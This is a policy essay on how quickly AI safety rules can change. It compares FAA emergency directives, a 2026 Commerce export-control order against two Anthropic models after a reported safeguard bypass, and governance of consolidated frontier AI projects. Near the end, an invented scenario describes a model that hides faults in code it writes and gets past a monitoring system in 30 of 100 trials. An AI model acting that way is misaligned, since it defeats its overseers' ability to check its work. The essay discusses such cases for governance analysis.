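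Tacit acceptance speeds up only the last stage. Governments still have to agree on a text, and changes to the treaty's main articles still need explicit acceptance. In 2017 IMO agreed to study how its rules should apply to ships that can sail without a crew. Under its 2025 roadmap, governments would adopt a binding code by July 2030. The code would come into force in January 2032, after an 18-month tacit acceptance period and more than fourteen years after IMO agreed to the study.

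The method would save little time for the AI Act's standards, because assessment and citation took only three months for EN 18286. Replacing those steps with a 30-day window for the Commission to object would have given the standard legal force after about 39 months instead of 41. The method could save years where an expert body has already finished a new edition and a regulator needs a full rulemaking to adopt it, as with the forklift standard. A legislature worried about private lawmaking could limit the method to stricter editions.

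## Emergency orders in aviation and frontier AI

When a danger is urgent, a government agency can sometimes issue a binding order without consulting anyone first. Such orders are the government's fastest way to change a safety rule, and may take effect within days. US aviation regulators use them routinely. In June 2026 the federal government used one against two of Anthropic's models, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models.

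### The Boeing 737 MAX directive

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent US operators of the 737 MAX an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2018-23-51* (2018) warned that if a single sensor gave much too high a reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the flight control system could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down.

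The Administrative Procedure Act lets US agencies skip notice and comment, and the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, if they have "good cause", for instance when consultation would be impracticable. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the version of the order published that December, the FAA found that the risk to the flying public met this test. It accepted comments until 22 January 2019, when the order had been in force for 76 days.

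Operators had three days to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, started moving on its own. The FAA estimated that this would take one hour per aircraft and cost $3,825 for all 45 on the US register. AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max* noted that the directive did not ground the aircraft. *US regulator issues emergency directive on new Boeing 737s* (Creedy, 2018) reported that it resembled a bulletin Boeing had already issued. The FAA acted quickly partly because it relied on the manufacturer's analysis.

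### Why a second aircraft crashed

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, 123 days after the directive. The two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault but had not changed the software that caused it, which still relied on one sensor. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew of Flight 302 cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor, as the procedure required, but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. American investigators put more weight on how the crew handled the aircraft's speed. Even if the crew made mistakes, the procedure was a weak safeguard because it depended on surprised pilots doing everything right.

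The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. The FAA (2019) explained that satellite tracking had shown similarities between the two flights, which raised the possibility of a shared cause. A permanent correction did not come until November 2020, when the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the first directive and required new flight control software and crew procedures.

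The 2018 directive was inadequate on the day it took effect, even though its process delay of nine days made it almost perfect by the earlier formula for a rule's age. The FAA called it "interim action" but set no date for final action. If the directive had expired after 60 days, the agency would have had to decide in early January whether new manual pages were enough.

An emergency directive can require much more. In November 2025, an engine and its pylon detached from an MD-11 cargo aircraft during takeoff. Four days later, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-23-51* (2025) grounded aircraft of that type until operators had inspected them, although nobody yet knew the cause. Regulators need to know less to ground an aircraft than to choose the right repair, but grounding costs airlines far more than an hour's work.

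### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It had reportedly found thousands of them across major operating systems, according to CSIS. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation but now considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process that would let companies release such models after proving them safe.

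Voluntary testing came first. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing unit inside NIST, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The executive order met a delay. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to an event. President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

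- The agencies had to create a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. It also gives nobody a right to sue over how agencies carry it out.

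### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's review, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter had nearly the same effect as using the shutdown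 power that California began considering later that year.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter lacked specific details of the security concern.

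| Date in 2026 | Step | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Nobody else |
| 5 May | CAISI announces three new testing agreements | Companies that agreed |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
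| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | – |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary review framework | Federal agencies |

Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after training a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

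### The case for emergency powers

The directive took effect three days after the models' release, whereas California will probably need about 17 months to correct SB 53. It applied only to two named models, so it did not restrict the rest of the industry. Officials relaxed it after 14 days and withdrew it after 18, and no statute could have been tightened or loosened that quickly.

That speed could be essential in a worse case. Suppose someone published a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, for a model that can write working attacks on common software. Attackers could collect new exploits every day they had access, and would keep them after access was cut off. A duty to publish a safety framework would not help much, and even an embedded evaluator could only warn of the danger.

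On the day of the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Two days earlier, it had proposed a testing regime modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed.

### The case against this one

Emergency orders rest on whatever evidence is available in the first few days. That evidence led the FAA to ask for too little in 2018, and Commerce may have asked for too much. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion. But Spencer Fane reports that more than 80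 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated, and the letter contained no evidence that could be used to check their view.

The directive also suited the danger poorly, because it restricted access by nationality when anyone could use the technique. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality that evening, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the gap in its safeguards still open. Commerce chose the restriction that export law made available, and the directive worked as a safety measure largely because Anthropic couldn't cut off only the users it covered.

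There was also no published standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government acts. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a technique on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models produced the same results. A company that writes a standard after such a dispute has reason to favour criteria that support its side, so a regulator would need to check the standard before relying on it.

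### An untested legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

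Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person.

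Both grounds also depend on treating the use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 online sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. It points out that engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreign national the program as an export of its source code. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

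No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion. A short emergency order can easily escape judicial review this way, because it may do its damage and end before a judge rules, while the agency keeps the power to issue another. In his withdrawal letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

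### Dependence on who holds office

Few people had to approve the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that it had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. In February and March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for those actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Just Security noted speculation that the June directive also singled Anthropic out.

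The evidence for that suspicion is circumstantial. Commerce had a specific report about Anthropic's model and withdrew the controls within three weeks. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, which suggests a wider concern about cyberattacks. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell a security decision from a political one, and a more permissive official could use the same discretion to ignore a dangerous model.

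The FAA's directives are also quick, but they give outsiders more to examine. The 2018 directive applied to every 737 MAX and named the fault, the legal authority and the engineer to contact. Operators could ask the FAA to approve another way of complying. The agency also opened a public docket, though comments came late. None of this prevented a bad decision, but it let outsiders compare what the FAA had required with what happened next.

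| | FAA directive on the 737 MAX | Commerce directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make | Nine days after the crash | Three days after release | 60 days after the order |
| How often revisable | At any time | At any time | At any time |
| Who may revise | FAA | Commerce Department | Several agencies, with the NSA director setting the threshold |
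| Direction so far | Tightened to a grounding, then replaced by a permanent repair | Relaxed after 14 days, withdrawn after 18 | Unknown, because the text is secret |
| Outside check | Public docket and courts | One lawsuit, dropped before a ruling | None that the public can see |

### A review framework that nobody can read

The executive order was supposed to lead to a more regular process. On 3 August a White House official said that agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House did not publish the finished framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions*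 (2026).

The known details come from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, a developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in the review.

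Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its cyberattack tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities officials worry about most. Officials can also change a classified threshold overnight, without the delays that affect statutes and technical standards. However, the order classifies only the tests and the threshold, so it does not require the White House to withhold the rest of the framework, such as who may become a trusted partner or how a developer can challenge a decision.

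Companies outside the talks have the most to lose. Critics warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders can't learn from the results of a hidden evaluation. Officials had already reduced public information in June by telling CAISI to pause its published reports on models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

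Five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which standards, legal powers and agencies it would rely on when restricting a model, and how a company could seek reconsideration. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The description is fair in one respect, because after the June directive a company that declines a voluntary review knows that Commerce can threaten criminal penalties. But the review covers models that are nearly ready for release, so it would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began during testing.

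### Federal laws that depend on missing tests

A statute could replace these improvised arrangements with published rules and a right of appeal. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to produce transparency reports and undergo independent verification, and it would override state frontier safety laws for three years. The same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI proposed annual audits and a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, and it also wanted federal law to displace state rules.

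In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that a federal law could cancel state laws before its own requirements work, so developers may face neither the old duties nor effective new ones. Congress can cancel state laws on a chosen date, but it can't create reliable tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or a profession of qualified assessors, just by passing a law. Khan is criticising OpenAI's blueprint, but the concern also applies to the House draft, which likewise combines federal override with verification by a profession that barely exists.

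If the override began in January 2028 and CAISI needed two years to prepare its tests, SB 53's duties would end immediately, but the federal evaluations wouldn't start until January 2030. By then, capability would have doubled six times at the four-month rate, and one year of the three-year override would remain. Preparing the tests may take longer than two years. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

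OpenAI's blueprint would also let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could evaluate ten models a year and developers submitted fifteen, they could release five without a completed evaluation, and more if submissions rose. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also questions the need for a new private auditing industry when there are only about five frontier developers, since government staff might be able to assess them sooner and more independently.

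Khan considers transparency reports ready to enact because SB 53, the EU code and companies' own frameworks already provide templates. Congress could start by requiring these reports and leave state laws in force until CAISI had working tests. Developers that want a single national rule would then have a reason to help build the tests quickly, but also a reason to call weak tests good enough.

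## The internal safety policy of a consolidated frontier project

A consolidated project would be a single organisation, national or international, that did all frontier AI development in its territory. Statutes, codes, technical standards and emergency orders regulate AI developers from outside, but the project's safety rules would be internal policy, which its leaders could change without a bill or a comment period. How quickly and how well they would do so depends on who holds the authority, and some published proposals barely address that question.

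### Who would set the policy

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute threshold. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checking finished models comes too late, because an advanced system may improve rapidly during training. MAGIC could therefore abort a training run that showed signs of danger.

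The proposal does not say who would decide that a model is safe, who would write the safety policy or who could overrule it. It names no council, director or voting rule. It mentions a monitoring agency once, to ensure that MAGIC follows the best safety techniques, but does not state the agency's members or powers. *Taking control* (2023), a later description of MAGIC, would let development go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial, but does not say what happens if the leaders disagree with the experts.

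A "CERN for AI" would be modelled on the European particle physics laboratory. *Building CERN for AI*, a proposal from the European think tank CFG, would have expert boards give guidance but leave ultimate control with the member countries, which could overrule the experts. The first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada. CFG favours making the project a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU body that the Council creates by regulation. Such a body could pool European research, but it could not stop American or Chinese companies.

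The philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is a much more specific proposal, modelled on the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, under which the project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and the other founding members, among them Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes.

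Members would also need two-thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which would be the project's safety framework. But the draft has no rule for changing that policy and no emergency procedure. Changes to the policy aren't on the list of major decisions, so on one reading the United States could weaken it alone, even though it would have needed allies' votes to adopt it.

The two-thirds rule may also protect the allies less than it seems to. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity, but they would get no votes. If they bought all of it and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The plan as MacAskill summarizes it would prevent this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, but the voting clause in his draft treaty omits that condition.

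The leaders of each founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and decrypting the model weights would require two-thirds of the founding members. These checks could stop the work but not improve the safety policy.

### The argument from speed

The argument that a consolidated project escapes regulatory lag has four premises:

1. The project's own staff see new capabilities first.
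2. One authority can change tests and safeguards at once.
3. No legal text needs amending.
4. No rival gains when the project pauses.

If all four conditions hold, the process delay shrinks to days. A policy that leaders revised every month, with two days of preparation, would be about half a month old on average. If capabilities double every four months, that is about a seventh of a doubling, a far shorter lag than any statute could achieve.

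### What ITER's staff already knew

People who train a model will usually notice a new ability before a regulator does, though California alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. Even when staff do notice, the discovery helps only if someone with the power to stop the work hears about it and acts.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together in southern France. Its founding agreement, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), makes the director-general responsible for safety and requires the organisation to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. ITER's immunities as an international body do not reduce that obligation.

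France authorised the ITER fusion reactor in 2012. A year later the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, set several hold points, which are stages of construction that ITER may not begin without permission. One of them covers assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that will contain the fusion reaction. Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, explains in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that ITER considers welding the first two sections of the vacuum vessel together irreversible.

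ITER applied for permission on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. It refused on 25 January 2022. In its letter to the director-general, ASN (2022) listed problems that affected one another. The radiation maps did not show that ITER could limit people's exposure, partly because they did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive in use. The shielding design was unfinished, and heavier shielding would put more weight on the concrete slab under the reactor. ITER's model of the building left out recent changes in weight, the most severe earthquake it had to consider, and existing damage, such as the slab's separation from some of its earthquake supports. The first two vessel sections were also the wrong shape, so the planned welding method might not work. ASN recommended a thorough design review with outside contributors.

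ITER already knew about several of these problems. Its staff had found the misshapen sections, whose deviations Perrier describes as limited, and had told ASN about large uncertainties in how much radioactive material an accident could release. ASN's main contribution was to consider the problems together and withhold permission until ITER had resolved them.

In May 2022 ITER lowered the first vessel section into the reactor pit, still without permission to weld it. By the end of the year it had announced a further delay, because that section and two others needed repairs and the thermal shields had corroded. ASN reported that its inspections had revealed "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER handled some manufacturing faults, and stressed that ITER needed to provide information promptly and fully.

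*Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, by ITER's director-general (Barabaschi, 2025), says that the project restarted assembly of the reactor's core in September 2024 and has regained the regulator's trust. ASN, now part of a larger authority called ASNR, reported that ITER had placed three of the nine vessel sections in the pit by the end of 2025 and planned to apply for permission to assemble the vessel in 2026. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* records the arrival of the sixth section. The refusal had stood for almost four years by the end of 2025, but ITER probably lost most of that time to repairs it needed anyway. A month after the refusal, Perrier wrote that it had not affected the schedule. If ITER had welded the misshapen sections together first, repairing them would have been much harder.

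The French rules did not always suit the project. They classed the vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category based on fission reactors, where pressure is the main load. In ITER's vessel, pressure matters little compared with electromagnetic forces. ASNR exempted the vessel in April 2026 (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026), more than thirteen years after France authorised the reactor. Under an internal policy, the project could have dropped the requirement as soon as the engineers agreed that it didn't fit.

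### Bad news inside an AI project

A consolidated AI project might be worse than ITER at passing on bad news. For security, MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. The project would vet its research before sharing it with other scientists, even those from member countries. These measures would make theft harder, but also make it harder for a worried researcher to reach a member government. Under Intelsat for AGI, the first people to see a dangerous capability would work for the contractor, and the draft treaty sets no deadline for telling the voting governments.

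A consolidated AI project that enforced its own safety policy would have the same conflict of interest as the US Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated it. By the early 1970s, some experts in the commission's own laboratories doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work in a severe accident. The commission was reluctant to air those doubts, which came out in long public hearings in 1972 and 1973. Critics argued that an agency whose success depended on building reactors would be too easy on them. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved development to a separate agency.

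Sometimes experts don't report a danger because they haven't recognised it, and until somebody does, a project gains nothing from being able to revise its safety policy in a day. On 19 September 2008, an electrical connection failed during tests of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, damaging the machine and releasing helium into the tunnel. CERN reported that its safety systems worked as expected and that nobody was at risk, but its director-general called the incident "unforeseen".

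### How freely CERN writes its own rules

CERN is the closest existing example of a joint project that makes its own safety law. As an intergovernmental organisation, it takes French, Swiss and international rules into account but writes its own, and the host country's law applies only where CERN has no rule. CERN can revise its rules whenever it wants, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the time, and some of them are old. When CERN introduced a new system of safety regulations in 2006, it kept the earlier codes in force until it could replace each one.

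CERN also needs French and Swiss agreement on its radiation safety rules. A treaty (*Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française*, 2010) requires CERN to submit these rules, and any substantial change to them, to the two countries' authorities. The authorities recognise a rule in writing if it gives guarantees equivalent to those of their own regulations. The three parties meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call an extra meeting. If meetings were six months apart and a change had to wait for the next one, the average delay would be three months, or three-quarters of a doubling at the four-month rate.

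The authorities visit the site on agreed dates, and more often if necessary. They write a letter after each visit, and CERN has to respond to their observations. Either country can also ask CERN to suspend operations to protect that country's safety. ASNR reports that the French and Swiss authorities made two joint visits in 2025. That is a fairly light check for a laboratory whose hazards are well understood, and it would be much too light for frontier AI, where capability might double one and a half times between visits.

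Before their tripartite treaty with CERN, France and Switzerland supervised the same machines under different agreements, which CERN found increasingly difficult because it is technically a single site. The treaty took about 18 months to negotiate and came into force ten months after signing. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) says the treaty covers all of CERN's present and future installations. An international AI project would face the same problem on a larger scale. Intelsat for AGI would put half of its computing capacity in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, each with its own AI laws, and the draft treaty doesn't settle whose safety law would apply in which data centre.

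### Councils and founding treaties

ITER's governing council normally meets twice a year, though a member or the director-general can request an extra session. It needs unanimity to appoint a director-general, set the total budget or change the main management structure. On most other matters it seeks consensus and, if that fails, uses weighted votes, but decisions about safety and licensing law also need the European Union's consent. The director-general manages safety from day to day and can make some changes without the council.

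An AI project would probably divide its decisions in a similar way. The director could approve a better monitoring tool in an afternoon. Stopping the main training run for three months would affect the budget, the schedule and the members' expected returns, so the council would want a say. The project would be slowest to adopt the most expensive safeguards, which are often the ones that matter most.

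MacAskill's plan avoids much of this by letting the United States run the project day to day and giving other countries influence over a few decisions. Forethought presents this as a way to keep bureaucracy from slowing the project. It would probably work, but the project would gain speed by relying on one government's judgement. MacAskill lists poor decisions, bureaucracy and concentration of power among his main hesitations about an international project.

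A project can change its safety policy without amending a legal text only if its founding treaty allows the new policy. Amending the ITER agreement requires a unanimous recommendation from the council and then formal acceptance by all seven parties. If MAGIC's treaty set the compute threshold and had a similar amendment rule, one government could block a lower threshold for years.

Drafters can make a treaty easier to update by keeping details out of the main text. CERN's treaty lets the parties change its annexes at regular meetings, while changes to the articles need the full procedure. Intelsat for AGI proposes a treaty that would let the organisation adjust the compute threshold itself and would require only two-thirds of the votes to amend. The treaty would also be provisional, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

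| | Intelsat for AGI (proposed) | CERN's radiation rules | ITER under French law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make | No estimate | About 28 months for the 2010 treaty | Six years from signing the agreement to the French decree |
| How often revisable | No interval set | At any time, with meetings at least twice a year | Whenever French authorities see a need |
| Who may revise | Two-thirds of votes to adopt the policy; no stated rule for changing it | CERN, with French and Swiss recognition | ASNR and the French government |
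| Direction so far | – | Tighter in scope, since the treaty covers every installation | Pressure rules relaxed in 2026 |
| Outside check | Founding members' kill switches | Two joint visits in 2025 | Hold points, and five inspections in 2025 |

A column for MAGIC would be almost empty.

### Rivals that remain

A project gives up little by pausing only if nobody else can use the pause to catch up. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would meet this condition by having its members ban all other advanced AI development. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 that cloud-computing companies should block training runs above 10^24 operations, and they accept that this limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

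The threshold would have to fall very quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rises sixfold each year, so keeping the threshold at the same level of capability for three years would mean dividing it by 216, to 4.6×10^21 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4×10^14 useful operations a second in training, so one server with eight of them could reach that limit in about 17 days. A government can monitor a few hundred large data centres much more easily than every server of that size.

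Intelsat for AGI proposes a project whose members would ban outside training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that computing power, so the project would have no monopoly unless it lowered the limit immediately.

Other countries might also stay out. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founding member. He accepts that this kind of project is less likely to include China than one led by the UnitedNations, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. In response, he proposes building a large lead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times bigger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project could slow down at crucial points. This would bring AGI sooner, which he says he would gladly accept in exchange for more control. The trade is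 worthwhile only if the project does slow down later, and its leaders would be under pressure not to after spending so much to get ahead.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions of a joint project that would greatly improve safety, such as pausing and merging all the companies, are probably unrealistic, and that the realistic versions would do little. The essay assumes that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research. Anyone who thinks the main obstacle is unsolved technical work has more reason to want a shared laboratory, even one that competes with others.

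### When everyone follows the same mistaken policy

When there are several developers, outsiders can compare their safety policies. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, and Google DeepMind added a similar risk five months later, so readers could see that at least one company might be wrong. With a consolidated project, outsiders would have no such comparison, and any error in its policy would apply to every frontier model in its territory.

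Suppose any developer, including a single consolidated project, has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger and going ahead. With five independent developers, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, so at least one will almost certainly notice. But the chance that at least one of them misses it and goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

Five developers are therefore more dangerous than one if a single careless release is enough to cause a disaster, unless the first to notice the danger can warn the others and someone can make them stop. Having several developers is safer if the danger builds up slowly, because a warning has time to spread. Real developers share methods and staff, so their mistakes are less independent than the calculation assumes, and having five is less of an advantage.

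### A dangerous capability, day by day

In an invented case, a new test during a training run shows that a model can hide faults in code it writes for the project's researchers. The monitoring software misses the fault in 30 of 100 trials, up from 2 at the previous checkpoint. Existing rules require only an older test, which the model passes. The table compares what happens under an internal policy with a conscientious head of safety and under an external rule whose regulator can issue temporary orders. For the external rule, the table assumes that the developer does only what the rule requires.

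| Day | Internal policy | External rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The test gives the worrying result | The test gives the worrying result |
| 1 | Staff repeat the test and confirm it | Staff repeat the test and confirm it |
| 2 | Head of safety pauses training | Training continues, because the model passed the required test |
| 3 | Staff draft a requirement for the new test and a second monitor | Developer reports the result within the 72-hour deadline |
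| 5 | Director approves the new policy, which applies at once | Regulator's experts start to reproduce the result |
| 12 | The second monitor misses only 1 fault in 100 | Regulator orders a temporary pause |
| 16 | Training resumes | Training remains paused |
| 45 | – | Regulator proposes a rule requiring the new test |
| 105 | – | Public comment period ends |
| 195 | – | Regulator issues the final rule |
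| 225 | – | The rule takes effect |

The internal policy stops training ten days sooner and changes the requirement 220 days sooner. If the regulator had no power to issue temporary orders, the gap could last all 225 days, or almost two doublings.

The result depends on the head of safety acting on day 2. If the director had promised member governments a finished model that quarter, he might order more tests and let training continue in the meantime. People outside the project might not find out until a scheduled review on day 180. Let p be the probability that managers pause on day 2. The average time to a pause is then

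2p + 180(1 − p) days.

This is shorter than the regulator's 12 days only if p is above 94%. The regulator also relies on a report from the same managers, who might send it late or word it vaguely. An inspector who worked inside the project and saw the test results directly would be harder to mislead.

The developer could also do everything in the first column while the external rule applied, because such a rule usually sets a minimum. A careful developer can pause on day 2 and adopt a better test on day 5 without waiting for the regulator. An outdated minimum does damage mainly when it prevents a better method or takes up staff time, as the pressure rules could have done at ITER. Abolishing the regulator would therefore save a careful project little time, and nobody would be left to stop a careless one.

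### A consolidated project with its own regulator

ITER's hold points could be adapted to AI. The project would write its own safety policy and revise it as often as it liked, but it would need a separate regulator's permission for a few steps that are hard to reverse. These steps might be starting a much larger training run, using a new model for AI research, and releasing it. The regulator would not have to approve every new test between those points.

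The reviews would have to be much faster than ASN's. If the project produced a new model every four months and each model had to pass three hold points, 30-day reviews done one after another would take 90 of about 120 days. The regulator would have to keep its own staff on site and examine each model during training, so that most of the examination was complete by the time the project asked for permission.

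Proving a whole project safe in advance may also be impossible. ITER had difficulty making a conclusive safety case for the reactor's entire lifetime. ASNR reports that ITER now proposes to make a case for each phase, using what it learns in one phase to support the next. An AI project would need something similar, because nobody can demonstrate safeguards against abilities that haven't appeared yet. But working in phases carries a risk, because each success makes it harder to refuse the next phase when members have spent more money and expect results.

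The regulator's independence would be harder to arrange than it was for ITER. ASN belonged to the French state, and ITER's other members could not outvote it on French safety law. With a national AI project, the same government would own the developer and appoint the regulator. Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission helped by putting development and regulation in separate agencies with separate budgets, but the president still nominated the leaders of both. If its largest shareholder agreed, an international project could instead place its regulator under countries that held little of its equity.

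A regulator wouldn't restore the comparison between developers, but a variant of MAGIC that Hausenloy and colleagues mention might. It would be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. One laboratory could then test another's models and question its policy without any commercial reason to hurry. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that more sites would be harder to secure and control.

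### Separate companies with inspectors inside

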